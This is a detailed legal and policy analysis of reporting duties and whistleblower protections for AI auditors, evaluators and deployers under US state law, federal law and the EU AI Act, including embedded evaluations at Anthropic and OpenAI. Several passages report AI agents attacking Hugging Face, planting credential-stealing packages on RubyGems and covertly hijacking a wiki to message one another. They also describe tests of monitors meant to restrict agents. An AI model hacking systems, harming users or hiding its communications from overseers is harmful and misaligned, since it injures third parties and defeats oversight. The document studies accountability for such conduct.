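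Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes the redacted version with a summary and sends that version to the state agency and the Attorney General. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law-firm summary, describes the same sequence. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer must grant it but can still make the permitted redactions.

The Illinois act never requires the auditor to contact the Attorney General, and it gives the auditor no express right to do so. An auditor that finds a serious deviation meets its statutory duty by recording it in a report and giving the report to the audited company. Federal law, by contrast, requires auditors of public companies to notify the securities regulator in certain cases of illegality.

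The auditor might still report a critical safety incident through the public channel if it came across one. Its position would be weak, because the act expressly allows the developer to bind it to confidentiality and makes no exception for contacting the authorities.

The audit concerns section 10, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. A developer that hid an incident would break section 15 without necessarily violating the requirements the auditor has to check. The auditor could probably still cover the concealment indirectly, because section 10 requires the developer to follow its own framework, which must include how it identifies and responds to incidents.

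The state can partly get around the developer's control of the report. The act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests where they "come into the possession" of officials, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through a subpoena. A developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document also faces a fine. But an official reading a heavily redacted report may not know that the redacted text contains anything worth demanding.

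### California's registered auditors

California addressed auditing separately, in two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). CIO Dive reported that SB 813 concerns how outside organizations assess AI models and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

California's SB 813 is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes a framework under the state's Government Operations Agency for "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. He describes their role as assessment and standards, and mentions no duty to report a developer to the state.

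AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. According to CalMatters, the agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Natural persons (individuals, not companies) will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. For example, a developer's employee could report an auditor for signing off on tests it never examined.

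An auditor that sees misconduct by a developer may be barred from reporting it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes the 2025 version of the bill, which barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without the client's written authorization, except in listed circumstances. An auditor could still disclose information to comply with an enforceable subpoena or summons, defend itself in proceedings brought by the client, or answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. It could also share information under a confidentiality agreement when selling or merging its practice.

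Under that wording, an auditor may answer a regulator's question but may not raise the matter first. Regulators who have not heard of run 47 will not ask about it. Legislators changed "enrolled" auditors in the 2025 version of the bill to "registered" auditors in the final act, so they may have changed the confidentiality clause too. If they kept the same exceptions, California's auditors will be less free to report than Illinois's, who need only follow whatever confidentiality terms the developer imposes.

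Earlier versions also dealt with the auditor's independence. The one reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* prohibited an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of the audit. It also required the auditor to keep its supporting documents for at least ten years. A later investigation could use those records, but they would not alert anyone to the need for one.

Before SB 813 passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a plan for a new commission to set auditing standards and write procedures for suspending or terminating an auditor's registration. According to McNerney, the signed act instead puts the existing Government Operations Agency in charge. Suspension would be a strong sanction because an auditor without registration could not sell covered audits. Auditors would have more reason to report concealment if staying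 silent counted as misconduct, but the 2025 confidentiality clause would have made volunteering the information a breach.

### Whistleblower protection outside the developer

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or retaliation to stop them from reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that the developer has broken the act. Employees can sue, and can recover legal fees if they win.

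The definition does not specify who must employ the person. Read literally, it covers a tester employed by an evaluation firm who assesses these risks. On that reading, a developer could not use its agreement with the firm to stop the tester from writing to the Attorney General.

The rest of the act makes the narrower reading more likely. Developers have to tell covered employees about their rights, for instance by posting a notice in the workplace or writing to each of them once a year, and the provisions on court orders are written as if the developer can discipline or dismiss them. Legislators could also have included outsiders expressly, as they did in SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing risk. SB 53 therefore almost certainly does not protect self-employed contractors.

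An evaluator's staff may be better protected under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. It protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, and its wording does not limit this to breaches by their employer. An evaluation firm therefore could not lawfully dismiss a tester for reporting its client. The client could still end the firm's contract, and the tester might lose the job anyway. According to Plural Policy's digest, the earlier version of AB 1405 similarly barred auditors from preventing or punishing certain whistleblowing by their employees.

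New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so the state's general whistleblower law applies. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* defines "employee" broadly, including former employees and natural persons who work as independent contractors and are not themselves employers. A freelance tester hired directly by a developer can therefore qualify, but an evaluation firm cannot, because it is not a natural person and has employees.

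Employees of an evaluation firm are also in a difficult position in New York. Section 740 protects disclosures about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and the developer is only their employer's client. So New York's law is better than California's for individual contractors but probably worse for employees of evaluation firms.

The Illinois act uses SB 53's definition of covered employee, with the same ambiguity, and adds the state agency to the authorities an employee may approach. The act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors, which makes it even harder to read the protection as covering an auditor's staff. It gives individuals no right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act.

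The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity applies to contractors and customers' engineers as well as employees. But the Act refers to individuals rather than firms, and a developer might still sue for breach of contract.

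Laws that protect investors also protect some whistleblowers. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, protect employees of private contractors that serve public companies. An evaluator's employee who reasonably believed that a publicly traded developer was deceiving shareholders about a failed test could therefore invoke the Act if the evaluator retaliated against them for reporting it. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the Commission about a possible securities violation. Neither the Act nor the rule helps someone who knows of a dangerous model but has no reason to think that investors were misled.

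### The FRONTIER Act and pre-emption

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal channel for the public to report on frontier AI. It had not become law by early October 2026, so it does not currently require or protect any report. Its effect on the state laws would depend on pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or that Congress has chosen to override.

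If Congress overrode all state rules on frontier safety, an outsider could lose three state reporting channels and gain a federal one. That could help someone who does not know which state's law applies, if federal officials had to read the reports. It would be a loss if the new law displaced Illinois's audits without replacing them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

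The states have also prepared for a federal law that leaves their own in place. Each allows officials to designate federal rules whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rules counts as complying with the state's. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits of large developers. Designation changes the developer's duties but leaves the channels for public reports open.

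### The proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report certain foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models. This was the closest any American proposal came to imposing a duty on an outsider. President Biden had required the rule in an executive order the previous October. The proposed rule covered models that could aid malicious cyber activity, and the order's provisional test for such models included the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the states later adopted.

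A cloud company would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of such a transaction, normally within 15 days. As in American export controls, "knowledge" meant more than actual knowledge. It included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, which officials could infer if a company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. Suspicion alone would not have been enough, so a provider that noticed an unusually large order from a foreign customer might have had nothing to report. But if it had told its sales staff not to ask what the computers were for, it could have been treated as having knowledge.

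The proposed duty was meant to inform the government which foreign customers were building powerful models on American machines. It suited what cloud companies can observe, since they can measure computing power and identify who pays for it even if they never see the model's answers. It did not require them to judge whether a model was safe or whether its developer had hidden a test, and it did not cover American developers training models for themselves.

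President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, removing the instruction behind the reporting requirement. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the requirement never applied to cloud providers.

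## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires several kinds of outsider to tell an authority about problems with an AI company's products or conduct. No American law on frontier AI does this. However, only one of the European duties applies so far, and none covers an evaluator such as Irregular.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI models and AI systems separately. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It sets extra obligations for the most powerful, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". High-risk AI systems are products with a sensitive use, such as sorting job applicants or helping to diagnose patients. The "provider" is the company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, so the provider of a frontier model is normally its developer.

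The chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply a year later, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. This law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as reasons. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. According to the National Law Review, medical devices fall in the later group.

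### The representative of a foreign developer

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company that accepts a written mandate to deal with the authorities on the provider's behalf. Providers of freely licensed models with public weights are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

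Under Article 54(5), the representative must end its mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaking its obligations under the Act. It must also immediately tell the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, that it has resigned and why. The wording comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act as of 30 July, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

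The trigger combines actual belief with an objective test, so the representative does not need proof that the provider is breaking the Act. It does need reason to think so, and a dangerous result that the provider handled lawfully would not be enough.

The representative's mandate must empower it to verify that the provider has met its obligations and drawn up the required technical documentation, which includes the results of the provider's own evaluations. The representative keeps a copy of this documentation for ten years. In the run 47 example, it might find that the file records the failure and the published report omits it. If the developer had also left run 47 out of the file, the representative would know less than the evaluator who noticed the gap in the logs.

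In Kraakman's terms, Article 54(5) makes the representative both a gatekeeper and a whistleblower, because it must withdraw its cooperation and report. A foreign provider needs a representative to market its models, so the resignation causes it some trouble. The representative also loses a client by resigning, which gives it an incentive not to examine the provider's file too closely.

The Act does not require the representative to be independent. A developer can appoint its own European subsidiary, which is unlikely to report its parent. A provider established in the EU does not need a representative.

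It is also unclear who could punish a representative for failing to report. The Act's list of fines covers representatives of high-risk providers, who have a parallel duty under Article 22(4), but it does not mention Article 54. The Commission can fine model providers, but the Act does not expressly empower it to fine their representatives. Member states must lay down penalties for any infringement by an "operator", a term that includes authorised representatives, yet only the Commission enforces the chapter on models.

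### Customers, importers and distributors

The remaining duties concern high-risk systems and apply along the supply chain. An importer brings a foreign provider's system onto the European market, and a distributor sells it on. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital. Most of their reports go to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The table follows Osborne Clarke's text. Only the duty in the table's top row already applies.

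| Outside party | Trigger | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Representative of a model provider, Article 54(5) | "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is in breach | The AI Office |
| Representative of a high-risk provider, Article 22(4) | The same | The market surveillance authority and any body that certified the system |
| Importer, Article 23(2) | "has sufficient reason to consider" that the system breaks the Act, is falsified or has falsified documents, and the system presents a risk | The provider, its representative and the authorities |
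| Distributor before sale, Article 24(2) | "considers or has reason to consider" that the system breaks the requirements, and it presents a risk | The provider or importer |
| Distributor after sale, Article 24(4) | The same | The provider or importer, and the authorities |
| Deployer that sees a risk, Article 26(5) | "have reason to consider" that use according to the instructions may present a risk | The provider or distributor, and the authority |
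| Deployer after a serious incident, Article 26(5) | "have identified a serious incident" | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |

The Act's idea of "risk" comes from product-safety law. Broadly, a system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use.

The "sufficient reason" standard for importers seems to require somewhat more evidence than plain "reason". A distributor has to consider only "the information in its possession" and need not look for more, although it must check certain markings and documents before it sells the system. The deployer's duty to report a serious incident starts later than any of these, because it applies only once the deployer has "identified" the incident and so more or less knows that it happened.

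Only the importer's duty is triggered by falsified documents, and none of the other duties addresses concealment more directly. An importer that finds a forged test record must keep the system off the market, but it has to notify the authorities only if the system also presents a risk. If the system seems harmless, the importer can return it to the provider without telling the authorities about the forgery.

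A distributor that discovers a dangerous defect before selling the system must withhold it and inform the provider or importer, but Article 24(2) does not require the distributor to inform an authority. The provider could then look for a less careful distributor. If the distributor discovers the defect after putting the system on the market, it must also inform the authorities.

Importers, distributors and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small companies is the lower of the two amounts.

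The duties of importers and distributors may be narrowed before they apply. The Omnibus requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, cases in which existing product-safety law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and allows it to limit some of the Act's obligations in those cases. The provisions it may limit include Articles 23 and 24, which cover importers and distributors, but not Article 26, which covers deployers.

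### Evaluators, certifiers and suppliers

The Act defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. An evaluator is normally none of these. Even if the Act had applied in full in the spring of 2026, Irregular would have had no duty under it to report its clients.

A supplier of models, tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement does not oblige the supplier to contact a regulator. A frontier developer's cloud company has no reporting duty either.

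The closest European equivalent of an AI auditor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy about everything they learn, except towards the national authority that supervises them. They can therefore tell that authority about a suspicious test record without breaching secrecy, but the Act does not expressly require them to do so unprompted.

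A notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate must inform its supervising authority and the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a provider to hide a failed assessment by applying to another body. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, gives its report only to the developer. However, notified bodies assess high-risk systems, and a frontier model does not need a certificate from one.

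### Complaints, alerts and whistleblowers

Some outsiders may report even though they have no duty to do so. Article 89 gives a downstream provider, a company that builds its own AI system on someone else's model, the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and the company's reasons. Such a company could learn a good deal from the model's failures in its own product. But it also depends on the provider for that product, so it may prefer to complain privately.

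Article 85 lets any person or company "having grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority. The Commission, however, has exclusive power over the rules for general-purpose models. An evaluator with evidence against a frontier developer can write to the AI Office, but it lacks the formal right of complaint that a downstream provider has.

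The threshold is lower for the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, it may issue a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model. Panel members do not routinely see a developer's internal records, so they may need an outsider to give them grounds for suspicion.

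Individuals have the strongest protection. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) to reports of violations of the AI Act. The directive protects people who learn of a violation through their work, including the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A tester at an evaluation firm is therefore covered. It is uncertain whether California's SB 53 would cover the same tester, and New York's general whistleblower law probably would not.

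The tester needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. Reasonable suspicions about a breach and knowledge of an attempt to conceal one both count as information. The tester may go straight to an authority without raising the matter internally. Going to the press is riskier because the directive protects public disclosure only in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

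Under the directive, a confidentiality agreement cannot waive these rights, and a whistleblower is not liable for breaking one if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also counts cancelling a contract for services early as retaliation, and protects organisations that the whistleblower owns or works for. If a tester reported a developer, the developer could not lawfully punish the evaluation firm by ending its contract.

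The firm cannot be the whistleblower, because the directive defines a reporting person as an individual. The information must also concern a breach of the law, so a tester who reports a dangerous but lawful result is less sure of protection. The directive works through the laws of each member state, which may be of little use to someone testing an American model in Tel Aviv. The AI Office has run an online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025, but the channel does not guarantee that a court will protect the people who use it.

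### What developers must report themselves

Whether a representative has to resign and report can depend on whether the developer had a duty to report in the first place. Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must report relevant information about "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

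- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces the difficulty to how the Act was drafted. The definition of a serious incident refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system. Legislators added the chapter on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition to it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. That left harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, did not require a report.

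The Commission interprets the duty more broadly. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. The Institute infers from the second example that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed is clearer on this point, since it calls for a report if a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to such a breach. But the code is voluntary, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

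OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public software library for the Ruby programming language. In that incident, OpenAI's agents flooded the library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute also cites a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI has not said whether it reported that breach.

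The literal definition would probably not have required a report on the Australian portal unless the breach did more than expose records. Exposure alone causes no physical damage or irreversible disruption. It might violate patients' privacy, but the definition refers to obligations under EU law, which rarely governs a public health service in Australia. OpenAI's duty to report would then depend on the Commission's wider reading. The Australian authorities, as the victim, had no obligation under the Act to tell the Commission. A representative might have had one, but only if it had reason to think OpenAI's silence violated the Act, and it could cite the same doubtful definition as OpenAI.

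An incident without a clear victim is even harder to classify. Over two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report, but a spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent it. The code of practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki incident caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. TNW also notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover. Those researchers were allowed to tell the AI Office but were not required to.

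It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to unreleased models, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. An attack by internal models alone might go unreported.

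The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems and does not address Article 55, as Freshfields points out. Models with systemic risk have a separate reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute would go further and have the AI Office treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. It also wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count as serious incidents and to say whether near misses do. These changes would give developers fewer excuses for not reporting and also make it easier for a representative to recognise a breach.

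Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. An outsider's tip could therefore matter even where the definition of an incident is in doubt, because it could prompt the Commission to request the relevant information.

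### A hospital that suspects a hidden failure rate

Suppose that in September 2028 a private hospital in Spain starts using new software that looks for strokes on brain scans. The software is a medical device that needs outside certification, which makes it a high-risk AI system. According to the provider's instructions, it misses 3% of strokes.

In the first few weeks the software misses 2 strokes out of 20. A system with a true failure rate of 3% would miss at least that many about one time in eight, so the misses may be due to chance. The hospital has to monitor the software and, where relevant, pass what it observes to the provider, but it probably doesn't yet have reason to consider the system a risk.

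By January 2029 the software has missed 36 of 400 confirmed strokes, or 9%. At the advertised rate it would have missed about 12. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation, though the hospital's scanners or its mix of patients might be. The hospital does not need to settle that question, because Article 26(5) asks only whether it has reason to consider that normal use "may" present a risk. It must now do three things without undue delay:

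1. Inform the provider or the distributor.
2. Inform the market surveillance authority, which for a medical device is normally the national device regulator.
3. Stop using the software.

The count of missed strokes, the scans and the provider's instructions should be enough evidence. The Act also requires the hospital to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. A confidentiality clause in the purchase contract would not excuse the hospital from reporting.

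The hospital's duty to report doesn't depend on whether the provider hid anything. Suppose an engineer who has left the company tells one of the radiologists that its internal tests found a 9% failure rate before the launch. If the engineer comes forward in January, the hospital already has to report, and it would be sensible to include her account as an unverified claim. If she comes forward in the first weeks, when the software has missed only 2 strokes, a credible and specific account could be enough to give the hospital reason to consider the system a risk, and the duty might then start months earlier.

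If the provider had claimed a rate of 3% while concealing a true rate of 3.2%, the hospital would probably have no duty to report, because such a small difference hardly changes the risk. It could still complain to the authority under Article 85.

Telling a provider that you suspect it of hiding something gives it time to hide the evidence. If the hospital has identified only a risk, it can delay this by informing the distributor and the regulator instead, though the provider will soon hear of it. After a serious incident, such as a patient suffering lasting brain damage because the software missed a stroke, the hospital must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty under Article 73, which generally allows up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident,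 or 10 if someone has died.

The missed stroke should count as a malfunction. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy among the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which describes incident reporting as an early-warning system.

For medical devices, however, Article 73(10) limits notifications to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and leaves injuries and deaths to medical-device law. Article 26(5) contains no matching exception for hospitals, so it is unclear whether the hospital must also report the brain damage under the AI Act. The hospital has to contact the device regulator about the risk anyway, and can describe the injury in the same report.

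Once the provider becomes aware of the risk, it must investigate with the hospital and inform the authorities itself. If the hospital says nothing, it risks the same maximum fine as other deployers. A public hospital might escape the fine, because each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

In October 2026 the hospital would have no duty to report under the Act. Software already in use when the new rules start will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. For now, EU medical-device law requires the manufacturer to report, and only some member states require hospitals to do so too. American hospitals must report deaths linked to devices. The radiologist who heard the engineer's story could still report it to the regulator, because the whistleblower directive also covers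 breaches of product-safety law.

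## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither American nor European law on frontier AI requires evaluators to report what they find, so what they may tell a regulator or the public depends largely on the agreement that gives them access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. The evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to internal systems, staff and documents, usually at the developer's offices.

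An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sees only its answers. An embedded evaluator can also read the logs, question the engineers who ran a test and compare both with what the company published. They would be much more likely to notice if a developer had omitted run 47, the failed test in the earlier hypothetical case.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when it sent a staff member, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), someone on Anthropic's staff proposed the exercise. Anthropic uses AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside the company, and Rein tried to defeat some of the systems that monitor and restrict them. He had substantial access to those systems, and employees answered his questions throughout.

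He found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic, which fixed one within a day and others later. METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's already published report on sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model. Only an outsider with internal access could have compared the weaknesses with those claims. Because the result favoured Anthropic, the exercise did not show what METR would have done if the claims had been false.

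Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of his METR colleagues received a copy, with parts redacted. METR announced the exercise in March and published fuller findings in May, in a risk report that also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR publish that report without first approving it, but it omits some supporting context and does not mark every omission.

METR has not published its agreement with Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refuses to fix a weakness.

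### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible. As in Irregular's case, a duty to report might have begun earlier under an objective test, since the evidence was in OpenAI's own records.

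On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to fill gaps they had pointed out, bringing the total to six days.

The agreement limited the evaluators to seven questions about how the agents had behaved, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also chose the period they would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own investigation. METR had proposed a fuller inquiry for such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would also examine whether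 the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, which training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, are unusually open about what they could and could not see. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents made mistakes.

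At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they criticised the gaps, it supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether anything important was still missing, they picked 100 random messages from the message board the agents had used and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator could use the same method to look for a dropped test if it had an independent record, such as a list of every run started, to compare with the files it received.

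The evaluators were free to publish the scope and general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report. The evaluators opened the public report with a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said so. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe the cut, they could have warned readers by changing that statement.

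OpenAI's report and the evaluators' analysis were both published on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. The evaluators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. If OpenAI had hidden something in its report, the evaluators could have found out only after publication, and only if it concerned the events they had studied.

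The published terms do not seem to include any right to contact a regulator. The evaluators may have had more freedom as individuals than their organizations did. If the work took place in California, the state's general whistleblower law would have protected METR's employees against retaliation by METR, but OpenAI could still have refused to work with METR again.

### The promises of September 2026

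In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for developers to slow down. He committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent. The evaluators are to have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic may redact information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or dangerous to its security, but it may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable.

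These terms are better for evaluators than the ones OpenAI offered in July, which let it remove anything not already public. They still leave room for dispute, because a failed test of a new model can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists reporting incidents among the evaluators' tasks but does not say who would receive the reports.

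Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that he also promised to share more details soon. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

By early October, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an agreement with a permanent team of evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) returned to the subject with principles for AI legislation and an account of voluntary steps by Anthropic. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei presents five elements as the minimum for an effective law and opposes broad pre-emption. A law would matter more to evaluators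 than further promises, because a developer can withdraw access it granted voluntarily.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also among six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it cannot legally require the auditors to report. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. Auditors might be allowed to write to that person, but the accord does not appear to give them a formal route to the government.

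### Where an evaluator can take a finding

Charnock and colleagues set out four ways to handle a serious finding.

| Route | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No formal procedure | Evaluators give their findings to the developer, which responds as it chooses | Nobody senior has to see the findings or act on them |
| Senior employee | Evaluators share their findings with a named person responsible for safety, who must oversee the response | That person may play down bad news or lack the authority to act |
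| Board or other oversight body | Evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns past management | The body may not be independent or able to compel action |
| Government body | In exceptional cases, evaluators send a largely unredacted report to an authority | Developers face greater legal risk and may refuse to take part |

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start now by letting evaluators raise concerns with a senior employee and the board. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that could fill these roles, and OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. Evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every three months. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able, as arrangements mature, to go to the government if the board or other oversight body has failed to deal with a particularly serious concern. They doubt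 developers would agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers in early January that the developer left run 47 out of its published results. Under the recommended procedure, the evaluator first tells the senior employee responsible for safety, who may have approved those results and so have a reason to defend them. If the employee does nothing, the evaluator goes to the board. If the board also does nothing, the evaluator can describe the omission in its next public quarterly report, perhaps at the end of March. A regulator might therefore learn of the omission from that report, almost three months after the evaluator did, and the developer could have released the model by then.

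If the agreement contained an exit clause, the developer could withdraw and block the public report. Charnock and colleagues discuss such clauses as a way to attract reluctant developers, but conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings.

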